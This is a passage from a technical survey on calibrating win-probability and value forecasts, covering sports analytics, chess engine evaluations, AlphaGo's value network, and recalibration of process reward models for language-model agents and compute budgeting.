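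Li, Yu and colleagues could measure progress as a percentage only because they knew when each run had ended. The final length of a live run is unknown, so live checks have to use the step number or the share of the budget used. Their AUROCs also compare attempts at different tasks, so even the weak signal at the halfway point may partly reflect differences in task difficulty.

### How much a forecast should move

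Checks against outcomes treat each stage separately. A further test uses the whole series of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. If the forecast is a martingale that starts at p and ends at the outcome, 0 or 1, then

expected movement = p(1 − p)

Changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the expected square of the total change. The total change is 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p. Its expected square is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

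When the forecast starts at 1/2, the expected movement is 0.25, whether the run has three steps or 300. In the earlier game, three coin flips must give at least two heads. If the first two flips match, the result is settled and the forecast has moved from 1/2 to 3/4 to 1, or from 1/2 to 1/4 to 0, a movement of 0.125. If they differ, the forecast returns to 1/2 before the last flip, and the total movement is 0.375. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.25.

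The rule also holds for part of a run. Between any two points, the expected movement equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), which measures the forecast's uncertainty. The ratio of total movement to the total fall in uncertainty should therefore be close to 1.

The test detects the problem in the 400 invented runs at the start of this section. The expected movement, given the early ratings, is 0.2175 per run. At least 200 runs must drop from 70% to 40% to produce the late ratings, so the actual movement is at least 0.27 per run, which is at least 24% more than expected.

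Excess movement means that forecasts tend to drift back toward 50%. Augenblick and Rabin show that this can happen when a forecaster overreacts to new information or gives too little weight to what was already known.

Random error in the estimates has the same effect, which matters for values based on rollouts. At a true probability of 50%, an estimate from eight rollouts has an error variance of 0.031. Each change between two such estimates adds twice that, about 0.06, to the expected movement. Ten changes would add more than 0.6 to a total that should be 0.25, even though every estimate is unbiased. The test result then depends mostly on the number of rollouts. If a series of forecasts moves too much, Foster and Stine suggest filtering it to make it less volatile.

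A single run is rarely enough to reject a forecaster as miscalibrated. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their standard test only when the total movement across all runs is at least 3, which takes about 12 runs if each starts at a forecast of 50%. Reliable detection takes many more. In one of their simulations, the test detected a forecaster that overreacted to each new signal by 20% in 23% of cases with 30 runs and 62% with 100.

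Augenblick and Rabin also applied the test to real forecasts. On the baseball site FanGraphs, win probabilities for 11,753 games had an average movement of 0.23, compared with an expected 0.25, a ratio of 0.931. The forecasts therefore moved too little, although they describe them as well calibrated. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair had a ratio of 1.046, which fell to 1.012 when the researchers removed very small trades.

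A ratio of 1 is weak evidence that the forecasts are good. A model that forecasts 50% until the result is known always has a movement of 0.25, so it passes even if 90% of runs succeed. The test can't detect any error in changes that start from 50%, because a forecast already at 50% can't drift toward it. A forecaster can also pass while ignoring useful information, as long as its forecasts are consistent with the information it does use.

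*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) examines betting prices for more than 20,000 sporting events. Prices moved too much early in an event and too little near the end. These errors partly cancel out, so a ratio for the whole event would understate both.

### Checking an agent's value model

These checks can be combined into a short procedure:

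1. **Define success.** Decide what counts as success for the whole run, which agent will finish it, and how to count runs that reach their limit.
2. **Collect complete runs.** Have the agent attempt each of many new tasks several times. If the system normally stops low-rated runs, let a random sample of them finish, because otherwise nobody can tell whether their ratings were right.
3. **Check calibration by stage.** Choose points that are identifiable during a live run, such as steps 1, 5 and 10, and use one rating per run at each. Bin the ratings by rank and use Wilson intervals. If the system acts when a rating crosses a threshold, also check the first crossing in each run.
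4. **Keep the direction of each error.** Report whether ratings are too high or too low, separately for each agent. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) does this for coding agents, because an average can hide a large error for one of them.
5. **Compare with simple forecasts.** At each point, compare the Brier score with that of a constant forecast (the success rate of runs that get that far) and a logistic regression on step number and output length.
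6. **Compare attempts at the same task.** If the ratings will be used to choose between attempts, calculate the depth-matched AUROC.
7. **Check movement by stage.** Compare it with the fall in uncertainty, and allow for rollout noise.
8. **Calculate margins of error by task.** Resample whole tasks instead of single steps, since all the steps in a run share one outcome.

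## How much evidence is there for rare and late states?

On April 23, 2022, the visiting Boston Red Sox led the Tampa Bay Rays 2–0 in the bottom of the tenth inning, with two outs and a Rays runner on third. Keyes (2022), in *Talking Baseball*, found 12 games that had reached that state from 2000 to 2019, before the rule that starts extra innings with a runner on second. The visiting team won all 12, so counting past games gave Boston a 100% chance of winning. The next batter reached base on an error that let the runner score, and then Kevin Kiermaier hit a home run that won the game 3–2 for the Rays.

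Keyes also calculated Boston's chance from how often teams score. In 2021, teams with two outs and a runner on third went on to score exactly two runs 5.3% of the time and three or more 2.6% of the time. Two runs would tie the game, and each team would then win about half the time. Three would win it for the Rays. Boston's chance was therefore

1 − 0.053/2 − 0.026 ≈ 94.8%

Twelve wins in 12 games are consistent with a 94.8% chance of winning, since a team with that chance wins 12 times in a row 53% of the time. A team with a 78% chance still does so 5% of the time, so at one-sided 95% confidence we can conclude only that the true chance is above about 78%. It would take 299 wins without a loss to conclude, at the same confidence, that the chance is above 99%.

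The table below covers the whole half-inning. Its Wilson intervals are two-sided, so the one for 12 of 12 starts slightly lower, at 76%.

| Boston's lead | Outs | Rays runner on | Visitors' past wins | 95% interval | From scoring rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Second | 9 of 11 (82%) | 52–95% | 78.2% |
| 2 | 1 | Second | 25 of 30 (83%) | 66–93% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 2 | Second | 51 of 54 (94%) | 85–98% | 94.9% |
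| 2 | 2 | Third | 12 of 12 (100%) | 76–100% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 2 | First | 114 of 126 (90.5%) | 84–94% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 2 | Second | 63 of 69 (91%) | 82–96% | 85.4% |

All the estimates from scoring rates fall inside the intervals, so the two methods may well agree. The difference between two rows is less reliable than either row alone. For example, the runner had reached third on a balk, an illegal motion by the pitcher. This raised Boston's chance of winning from 94% to 100% according to the counts, but had almost no effect according to the scoring rates. As Keyes explains, the Rays needed two runs to tie, so the batter mattered more than the runner.

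Boston's loss changes the record from 12 of 12 to 12 of 13, or 92%, so a single game moves the estimate by eight points. A calibration check could easily miss this, because rank-based bins would group these few games with many others whose forecasts were also near 100%.

### Borrowing from similar states

The same thing happens in basketball. Deshpande and Jensen (2016), in *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning*, found only one game in seven seasons in which the home team trailed by 18 points after five minutes. The home team won that game, so counting past wins gave every home team in that position a 100% chance of winning.

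Their first remedy is *pooling*, which Maddox and colleagues later adopted for college basketball. It groups each state with others whose time is within three seconds and whose lead is within two points. Few possessions last six seconds or less, and none yields more than four points, so the true win probability should hardly vary within a group.

They then apply *shrinkage*, which pulls an estimate toward a value chosen in advance, and pulls harder when there are few data. Each group has 7 × 5 = 35 combinations of time and lead, and they add ten imaginary games to each combination:

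estimate = (real wins + imaginary wins) / (real games + 350)

The imaginary games are all wins for leads above 20 points and all losses for deficits above 20. For everything in between, half are wins.

In common states, the imaginary games make little difference. About seven minutes into a game, the group around a tied score has 17,724 observations, more than the 8,365 games in the entire data set, because a game counts once for each second it stays close to level, up to seven times. The observations could come from as few as 2,500 games. Deshpande and Jensen report standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.007 for leads of up to ten points at that time, but counting each game only once would make them up to 2.6 (√7) times larger.

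For the team trailing by 18, the estimate depends almost entirely on the imaginary games. If the group contains only that one game, counted seven times, the estimate is (7 + 175)/(7 + 350) = 51%. This is better than 100% but still much too high. Stern's formula, with μ = 5 and σ = 16, gives 19%. Shrinkage works well only when the value it shrinks toward is reasonable, and 50% is a poor choice for an 18-point deficit.

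Maddox, Sides and Harvill (2022), in *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability*, chose these values more carefully for college football. They asked 14 coaches and media experts to estimate win probabilities in various situations. The average answer set the share of imaginary games that were wins, and the more closely the experts agreed, the more imaginary games there were. For example, a first-quarter lead of 15 to 28 points received 16 imaginary wins and 3 losses, while a lead of more than 10 points in the last two minutes received 91 wins and 1 loss.

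They also made their groups smaller near the end of the game, when one score can matter a lot. The groups start to narrow with about 15 possessions left and include no neighboring states with two left. Late states can therefore have too little data even when many games reach them, because neighboring states are no longer similar enough to pool.

On four seasons of games, this model had a Brier score of 0.145, compared with 0.171 for Lock and Nettleton's decision-tree model, whose estimates tended to move toward 0 or 1 too early. Adding the teams' pre-game strength lowered the score to 0.125, but Maddox and colleagues chose the weight on pre-game strength using the test games, so that result is slightly optimistic.

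Boston's 94.8% comes from a *structural model*, which calculates a win probability from the rules and from how often smaller events occur. The model can use data from every half-inning that reaches two outs with a runner on third, whatever the inning or score. But the analyst has to assume that teams trailing by two in the tenth score as often as teams do in general. Such assumptions can be wrong. When Deshpande and Jensen fitted Stern's formula to their data, it generally underestimated the leading team's chance of winning and overestimated the trailing team's. They attribute this to the formula's strong assumptions and to fitting it only to scores at the ends of quarters.

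An analyst can also shrink the counts toward a structural estimate. With 50 imaginary games at 94.8%, Boston's 12 of 12 becomes 95.8%, and the loss lowers it to 94.3%. The number 50 is arbitrary, but the estimate now moves by 1.5 points instead of eight.

### A simulation with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true win probability in a real football game, so analysts can't directly measure the error in their estimates. Brill and colleagues calculated exact win probabilities for a toy version of football by working backward, so the error can be measured there. The ball starts in the middle of a field four yards long and moves one yard in a random direction on each play. When it reaches either end, one team scores a point and the ball returns to the middle. The team with more points after 56 plays wins, and a coin flip settles a tie.

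One simulation study trained a machine-learning model on 4,101 simulated games, the same number as in a real data set covering 16 years of professional football. The model used only the time, the score and the position of the ball. The study repeated this with 100 simulated data sets and compared the estimates with the true probabilities.

Plays from the same game share one result, so they carry less information than the same number of plays from separate games. To measure the loss, the researchers also trained models on plays that each came from a separate game. A model trained on all 229,656 plays from the 4,101 games was about as accurate as one trained on 128,296 plays from separate games, so the *effective sample size* was 56% of the number of plays.

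Brill and colleagues describe this as having about half as many games, but the comparison is between numbers of plays, so it does not mean that 2,291 independent results would have been enough. Keeping only one play from each of the 4,101 games produced a much less accurate model than keeping all 56 plays per game.

The other plays help because plays at different stages of a game provide data on different states. Two consecutive plays are less useful together. Their states are nearly the same, so the model tends to average them, but averaging can't remove the luck they share.

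The number of independent plays that would provide as much information as a set of linked plays depends on the number of games. With half as many games, the effective sample size fell to 31% of the number of plays, and with twice as many it rose to 84%. The researchers expect a lower share in real football than in their simulation because the real game has far more possible states.

### Resampling whole games

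The *bootstrap* is a common way to measure uncertainty. An analyst draws many new data sets at random from the original, with replacement, so in each one some items appear several times and others not at all. Training a model on each data set shows how much the estimates vary.

The bootstrap standard error depends on whether the analyst resamples individual steps or whole runs. Suppose an analyst has ten agent runs of 50 steps each, and five runs succeed. Resampling the 500 steps gives the success rate a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, as if there were 500 independent results. Resampling whole runs gives 16 points, which is the right figure because there are only ten results.

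Brill and colleagues tested several versions in their football simulation. Each was meant to produce intervals that contained the true win probability 90% of the time.

| What the bootstrap draws | Intervals containing the truth | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Single plays | 60% | 2.7 points |
| Whole games | 71% | 3.6 points |
| Whole games, then plays within each | 76% | 4.2 points |
| The same, but only 35% as many games | 90% | 6.3 points |

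Resampling whole games helps, but the intervals are still too narrow because a bootstrap only reuses old observations and so captures less variation than new games would. It also can't reveal a bias that all the retrained models share.

Brill and colleagues achieved 90% coverage only by drawing fewer games in the bootstrap, and they needed the true win probabilities to work out how many to draw. Analysts of real games don't know those probabilities, so they suggest tuning the bootstrap on a realistic simulator. Building one is hard, and one person they know spent eight months on it. Even the tuned intervals covered the true win probability only about 85% of the time when it was near 30% or 70%, where decisions still matter.

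### Why early states can be harder

Rare states can also occur early. In the football simulation, the bias was much worse at the beginning of the game than near the end. Brill and colleagues point out that large early leads are uncommon and that later states are easier to connect to the final result.

In the toy game, a team can lead by three points after six plays only by scoring every two plays. This has a probability of 1/64, so it happens in about 64 of the 4,101 games. The same team finishes three points ahead in about 317 of the 4,101 games. After six plays, the leading team's true win probability is about 80%, and 64 results estimate this with a standard error of 5 percentage points. A team that is three points ahead at the end has won, so its win probability is 100% and doesn't need to be estimated.

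For language models, late states can be harder for a trained value network to estimate. *VinePPO* (2024) compares such a network with rollouts while a model trains on reasoning problems. The network's errors grew at later steps, while the rollouts' errors shrank. The paper attributes the network's errors to later steps being more varied, whereas early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memory.

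As an answer gets longer, rollouts become more accurate because less randomness remains in its outcome, but a trained network becomes less accurate because fewer training examples resemble the answer. This shortage of examples is less of a problem in sports with a short list of game states, except for unusual combinations such as a large early lead.

### AlphaGo's training positions

A powerful network can also memorize results instead of learning what makes a position good. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a professional at full-sized Go. AlphaGo's value network predicts the winner from the board position.

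AlphaGo's developers first trained its value network on complete games between people. Successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network could memorize each game's result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones.

The researchers then had the program play against itself and took 30 million positions, each from a separate game. The error was now 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions. The gap had almost disappeared, which is strong evidence that memorization had been the problem. The fall in error on new positions from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret because the new data also came from a different kind of player.

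In the football simulation, using every play was much better than using one per game, whereas AlphaGo's solution was to use one position per game. The best choice can differ because a Go program can always play more games, while the number of professional football games is fixed. The football model also used only three features, which gave it less information to identify a particular game.

A value model trained on inherited labels can memorize its training runs, as AlphaGo's first value network memorized games. Eighty prefixes of one agent run share a label and most of their text. If runs are easy to generate, developers can take one prefix from each. Otherwise, they can keep all the prefixes and test the model on separate tasks to check for memorization. Splitting the data by prefix would put nearly identical texts with the same label in both the training and test sets.

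*Divergent Paths* separates its data this way, keeping a third of the tasks in each benchmark for testing. However, its predictor also uses finished runs with known results for every test task, usually four successes and four failures. The test is therefore relevant to reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeats each task many times, but not to an agent's first attempt at a new task. On AgentClinic, a set of simulated medical cases, the main results for each agent rest on only 13 or 14 tasks, though each task has about 50 runs.

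### What eight failures establish

Rollouts give each prefix its own results, but eight of them are little evidence that success is impossible. If all eight fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success probability is

1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 31%

A prefix with a target of 0/8 could still succeed almost one time in three, based on the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit. Lowering that limit below 5% requires 59 straight failures, and lowering it below 1% requires 299.

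Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, allow for this when deciding where a failed run became hopeless. They restarted coding agents from regular points in failed attempts to fix real software bugs, running eight continuations from each point. Where none succeeded, they increased the number to 24 and accepted the point as hopeless only if the upper limit on the success rate was below 15%. With no successes in 24 attempts, their formula gives a limit of 10%, while the exact calculation above gives 12%, so a run could still occasionally succeed from a point they call hopeless.

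This takes a lot of computation. With the main agent, each failed run required an average of 331 continuations, including about 55 to test whether AI judges could identify where the run went wrong. Only 70 of the 94 runs attempted could be reconstructed exactly, because some programs printed different values each time. Dropping the other 24 may make the remaining sample less representative.

More rollouts from the same prefixes also add little evidence about other tasks. The main agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It solved 77 of them every time and 28 of them never, so one attempt usually predicted the rest. If n runs are spread evenly over tasks, with m runs per task, the effective sample size for estimating the agent's success rate is

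n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same task. The counts from Shen and colleagues imply a ρ of roughly 0.75, so their 1,200 runs provide about as much information as 1,200/6.25 = 192 runs on separate tasks. Ten times as many runs on the same 150 tasks would raise the equivalent number only to 199.

Resampling by task accounts for this dependence. In their test of AI judges, 132 of 162 answers (81%) named either a step where the success probability did not fall or a step after its largest drop. A standard interval, which treats the answers as independent, runs from 75% to 87%. When the researchers resampled whole tasks, the interval widened to 70% to 92%, about what 48 independent answers would give. Even with this wider interval, the judges look poor at finding the step that mattered.

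### The runs that reach step 80

Runs still going at step 80 are a biased sample, because failed runs tend to last longer. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average than their successful ones, and varied more in length. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found the same pattern in all 19 agents they studied, with failed runs 14% to 112% longer.

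Hard tasks produce both longer runs and more failures, so the link between run length and failure does not mean that taking more steps causes failure. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the pattern reversed, with successful agents taking an average of 44.0 steps and unsuccessful ones 39.6. But better agents may work for longer. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the data can't show whether a long run by one agent is worse than a short run by the same agent at the same task.

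In an invented example, an agent starts 1,000 runs, mostly at easy tasks:

| Tasks | Runs started | Still going at step 80 | Of these, eventually succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| Hard | 300 | 150 | 9 (6%) |
| All | 1,000 | 164 | 16 (10%) |

A value model that forecasts 10% for every run at step 80 is calibrated at that step. But a rule that stops all runs rated below 20% would cut off runs on easy tasks, which have an even chance of success. The model has only 14 such runs to learn from, and seven successes in 14 are consistent with a true chance from 27% to 73%. Developers can get more evidence by restarting runs from late prefixes, provided the prefixes come from many tasks.

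Failed runs also supply many late prefixes. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that most failed runs continued long after they could no longer succeed. Agents that were repairing the wrong problem went on for a median of 21 more steps.

A step limit causes additional failures. Shen and colleagues gave each run 100 steps in total, so a continuation from step 80 had only 20 left. With the main agent, 31% of continuations ran out of steps, and all of these failed. The share that ran out was 62% when the original run had reached the limit and 6% when it had not.

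The researchers repeated their measurements on ten failed runs, but gave every continuation a full 100 steps. In four of them, the largest drop in success probability moved more than three steps later. A shortage of steps had therefore caused part of the loss that had seemed to come from the agent's work. A prefix with a 5% chance of success at step 80 might have a much better chance if the limit were 200 steps.

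## Does an estimate still hold for another player, model or set of rules?

Raising the step limit or having a different model continue a prefix can change its chance of success, even if the prefix stays the same. Chess is useful for seeing how large this effect is, because engines, grandmasters and amateurs reach similar positions and one program can evaluate all of those positions.

### One chess evaluation, three kinds of player

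Stockfish wins about half its games against itself from an evaluation of +1.00 and draws nearly all the others, so its expected score is 75%. Its chance of losing from a typical middlegame with that evaluation is about 1 in 21,000, according to the September 2026 curves.

Lichess, a free chess site, converts Stockfish's evaluations into forecasts for human games with a simpler curve:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

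Lichess's formula converts an evaluation of +1.00, or 100 centipawns, to 59.1%. This figure works better as an expected score than as the chance of winning, which is what Lichess calls it, because the formula gives 50% for a level position and many level games are drawn. The benchmark is games between players rated 2300.

The Lichess user jk_182 fitted the same kind of curve to stronger players in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*. The fit used about 4,500 recent tournament games in which one player was rated over 2500 and the opponent was within 50 points. The best-fitting constant was 0.007545, about twice Lichess's, and it gives an expected score of 68% at +1.00.

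| Displayed evaluation | Rated 2300 on Lichess | Grandmasters | Stockfish against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | 54.6% | 59.3% | 53.8% |
| +1.00 | 59.1% | 68.0% | 75.0% |
| +2.00 | 67.6% | 81.9% | 99.7% |
| +3.00 | 75.1% | 90.6% | over 99.9% |

Stockfish converts a large advantage almost every time, but it scores less from a small one than a grandmaster does, because its opponent defends well enough to draw. So no single multiplier can turn an engine's forecast into a human one. The grandmaster figure at +3.00 is probably too high, since jk_182 found that the curve it comes from overestimates scores from about that point upward. Tournament players also have much more time to think, so skill is not the only difference between the Lichess and grandmaster columns.

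The evaluation scale changes between engine versions. Stockfish 15.1, released in December 2022, redefined +1 from the value of a pawn to a 50% chance of winning, which made evaluations slightly smaller than in version 15. The refit of September 2026 changed the scale again. The refitted curve implies that a displayed +1.00 in the builds just before the refit meant a 79% chance of winning.

If a formula's constant is fixed, such changes also change its forecasts. When the refit turned +0.78 into +1.00, Lichess's formula would have raised its human forecast for the same position from 57.1% to 59.1%, and the grandmaster curve's forecast would have risen from 64.3% to 68.0%. Lichess doesn't state which version of Stockfish supplied the evaluations for its curve. Anyone who stores evaluations for later use should also store the engine version.

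One remedy is to use a separate curve for each level of player. The University at Buffalo chess-modeling lecture notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025) show a curve for more than 100,000 positions between players rated about 2000. It levels off at scores near 2.5% and 97.5%, so even players in hopeless positions scored the equivalent of one win in 40 games. The curve's slope depends on the players' rating, which the notes call a "nasty problem" because it is unclear whose win expectation to use.

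Lc0 (2023), the blog of Leela's developers, describes how the chess engine adjusts its win, draw and loss probabilities to the players' strength. The user enters both players' Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess strength). The engine then predicts fewer draws for weaker players and shifts the forecast toward the higher-rated side. It also treats more thinking time as stronger play, adding roughly 50 Elo points for each doubling.

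This corrects for how reliably such players convert an advantage on average, but not for how hard a particular position is. According to the Lc0 post, the search still finds combinations that are too hard for the players to find. If White is winning only because of a ten-move sacrifice that no club player would see, the forecast for club players will still be too high. The post does not report a calibration check of the adjusted probabilities.

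### A runner on second base

A change of rules had a similar effect in baseball. Since 2020, each half of an extra inning in the regular season has started with a runner on second base. *A Probabilistic Investigation of the Major League Baseball Modified Extra Innings Rule* (Hyland, 2022) used play-by-play data from 2019, before the change, to predict its effect. A team scores at least once 29% of the time when it starts with the bases empty, and 61% of the time when it starts with a runner on second and nobody out.

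The game continues if both teams score the same number of runs. Treating their scoring as independent, Hyland calculates

P(game continues) = p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + …

where p₀ is a team's chance of scoring no runs, p₁ its chance of scoring exactly one, and so on. The total falls from 53.5% under the old rule to 28.3% under the new one. With 2021 scoring rates, the method predicted that 61 games would last beyond the tenth inning that season, and 62 did. This is good evidence for the predicted length of games, but it doesn't test predictions of who wins.

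A one-run lead after the top of the tenth is worth less to the visitors under the new rule. Visitors with that lead used to win at least 71% of the time, because the home team failed to score in the bottom of the tenth that often. FanGraphs' *The Math Behind the Extra Innings Home Field Disadvantage* counts 389 such games under the new rule. In the bottom of the tenth, the home team lost 191 of them, won 86 and tied 112. If each team wins half of the games that continue, the visitors' chance of winning is now about 64%.

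An analyst with an old table could look up the state with a runner on second, nobody out and the visitors ahead by one. That estimate would be closer, but teams also play differently in extra innings. Based on how often teams score from that state earlier in a game, FanGraphs expected 177 losses, 91 wins and 121 ties for the home teams, which would give the visitors a 61% chance of winning. Home teams lost 14 more times than expected. FanGraphs suspects that defenses take more risks to stop the tying run, for example by moving the infielders closer to home plate. The difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be luck, though FanGraphs reports that home teams had the same trouble scoring a runner from third in extra innings from 2010 to 2019.

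The rule may also have removed the home team's advantage in extra innings. FanGraphs cites a home winning percentage of 49.3% from 2020 to 2024, down from 52.2% under the old rule. Newsday (2024) counts 465 home wins and 477 losses over those seasons. The standard error for 942 games is 1.6 percentage points, so the drop suggests an effect but doesn't prove one.

Current tables handle these games differently. Some public calculators exclude them from the data. Baseball Savant refers users to its ninth-inning figures for extra innings in postseason games, which have no placed runner. According to Baseball Reference's *Win Expectancy (WE) and Run Expectancy (RE) Stats*, its tables treat extra innings as "just repeats of the ninth inning", and its explanation doesn't mention the placed runner.

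Taken literally, that method would overestimate the visitors' chance of winning at the start of a tied tenth inning. It would count their runner on second but treat the home team as starting its half with the bases empty. The visitors score in about 54% of half-innings that start with a runner on second. Under the old rules, they would then have at least a 71% chance of winning, compared with about 37% if they don't score. Their overall chance would come out to at least 55%, although both teams get the same runner and the real chance is close to 50%.

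### One reward model, six language models

A process reward model has a similar limitation because its input does not identify the model that will finish a prefix. Park and colleagues measured the resulting errors for six open language models.

Each model wrote eight solutions to every problem, then eight rollouts from every prefix of each solution. The researchers compared the success rate of each prefix's rollouts with the score Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave that prefix, on MATH500 and on the 60 much harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the share of problems each model solves in a single attempt and the ECE before and after recalibration.

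| Language model | MATH500 solved | ECE before → after | AIME solved | ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 → 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 → 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 → 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 → 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 → 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 → 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 → 0.076 |
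| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 → 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 → 0.069 |

Overestimates account for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH500 and 97% to 99% on AIME. Part of this overestimation may come from the PRM's training labels, which combined success rates with judgments of whether each step was correct, making it partly a mistake-detecting PRM.

On MATH500, the expected calibration error (ECE) was largest for the weakest models. ECE was higher on harder problems for every model except Llama-3.2-1B, which had the lowest ECE on AIME even though it solved almost none of the problems. The PRM may have correctly given many of that model's steps low scores. On a second measure, which weights every bin equally regardless of how many prefixes it contains, Llama-3.2-1B had the highest error on AIME, at 0.49. So when the PRM did give this model's work a high score, the score was usually far too high.

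### Why rescaling the scores is not enough

The simplest way to recalibrate a PRM is to apply one correction to all its scores. *Temperature scaling* divides the PRM's raw output (the log-odds of its score) by a constant T, chosen using problems with known success rates. With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. No positive T can move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so this method can't correct a score of 0.90 for a prefix that succeeds 5% of the time.

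*Isotonic regression* is more flexible because it fits a step function that never decreases, so it can map 0.90 to 0.05 if the data support that. *Histogram binning* replaces each score with the average success rate in its bin. But all three methods use only the score. Suppose prefixes scored 0.90 succeed 80% of the time on MATH problems and 10% on AIME problems. A correction learned on MATH turns 0.90 into 0.80 for both, which leaves the AIME forecasts 70 percentage points too high.

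Park and colleagues found that simple corrections often helped with a weak model such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose scores were too high nearly everywhere, but those calibrated on MATH typically failed on AIME.

The paper's own method fine-tunes the PRM, so the correction can depend on the text of the problem and the steps. It trains on 500 problems from the MATH training set and changes only a small number of weights. The fine-tuned PRM estimates the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of each prefix's success rate instead of giving a single score. The ECEs in the table use the 50% quantile, or median.

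The technique is called *quantile regression*. For a quantile β, an estimate r and an observed success rate s, the penalty is

β × (s − r) if the estimate is too low, and (1 − β) × (r − s) if it is too high

For the 10% quantile, the penalty for an estimate that is too high is nine times the penalty for one that is too low by the same amount. If a group of similar prefixes all get the same estimate, raising it slightly adds 0.9 times the increase to the penalty for each prefix whose success rate is below the estimate and subtracts 0.1 times the increase for each prefix above it. These changes cancel out when a tenth of the prefixes have success rates below the estimate, which makes it the 10% quantile.

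The recalibrated PRM's ECE on AIME, averaged over the six models, was 82% lower than the original's. Much of this improvement probably comes from the PRM learning that AIME problems are hard, which helps in setting a budget but not in choosing between two attempts at the same problem. The gain may also be smaller in other set-ups. In the later tests by Ma and colleagues, a similar method cut the ECE on AIME by only 25%.

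On MATH500, the measure that weights bins equally got worse after recalibration for Qwen-2.5-7B and R1-Qwen-7B. This is hard to interpret because the paper's figures for that measure before recalibration match the ECE to four decimal places for all six models, which suggests a copying error.

### How many attempts to buy

A calibrated probability tells a developer how many attempts to pay for. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. For the chance of at least one success to reach C, this must be no more than 1 − C, which gives

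N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. With C = 0.99 and p = 0.05, the formula gives 89.8, so the developer needs 90 attempts. If the PRM overestimates p as 0.5, the formula gives 6.6, and the developer buys only seven. The chance that any of the seven succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, instead of the intended 99%.

To guard against this, Park and colleagues use the 10% quantile for p instead of the median. They prove that the chance of at least one success is at least C × (1 − β̃), where β̃ is at or above the chosen quantile level. With β̃ = 0.1 and C = 0.99, this lower bound is 89%. The proof assumes that the number of attempts has no upper limit and that new problems resemble the calibration problems, so it doesn't cover a PRM calibrated on MATH and used on AIME.

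They tested the formula with *best-of-N*, in which a model writes N complete answers and the PRM picks one. N could not exceed 64. The last two columns of the table show accuracy, with the average number of answers in brackets.

| MATH500 | Always 64 answers | Budget from original PRM | Budget from recalibrated PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 22.8% (1.0) | 46.2% (41) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 46.7% (1.0) | 62.2% (23) |
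| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 76.6% | 69.7% (1.0) | 75.4% (16) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.4% | 79.9% (1.0) | 83.7% (15) |
| R1-Llama-8B | 82.4% | 67.3% (1.0) | 80.4% (22) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 75.7% (1.0) | 85.7% (20) |

With the original PRM, the formula almost always allotted a single answer per problem, so accuracy stayed at the level of one attempt. The formula gives N = 1 only when p is at least 0.99, so before the model had written anything, the PRM must have rated nearly every problem at least 99% likely to be solved. The budget was also the same for all six models, because at that point the PRM's input is only the problem. The recalibrated budgets differ by model, so each model needs its own fine-tuned PRM.

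With the recalibrated PRMs, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points below that of always writing 64 answers, using 23% to 64% of the compute. On AIME the PRMs saved little, because the number of answers they set was still 58 to 64. Even so, accuracy fell from 26.7% to 18.0% for R1-Qwen-7B and from 18.3% to 12.2% for R1-Llama-8B, and rose from 11.7% to 18.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Most of these changes are probably due to chance, since AIME has only 60 problems. For Llama-3.2-1B, the reported accuracies were 0% and 1.7%, even though both methods wrote 64 answers every time.

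The formula also assumes that the PRM will pick a correct answer whenever there is one. A second PRM, ReasonEval, was poor at this. When it chose among 64 answers, R1-Qwen-7B got 62.8% of MATH500 right, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt. With ReasonEval, sampling fewer answers therefore improved accuracy, whichever method the developer used to set the number. With a third PRM, from Math-Shepherd, the original scores led to about 5.5 answers per problem, and recalibration sometimes lowered accuracy. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 75.2% with the original scores and 74.1% with the recalibrated ones, which led to about eight answers per problem.

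Park and colleagues also tried the formula in *beam search*, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the best. The standard version kept eight partial solutions and tried eight continuations of each. When the partial solutions had high estimated chances of success, one adaptive version kept fewer of them and the other tried fewer continuations of each.

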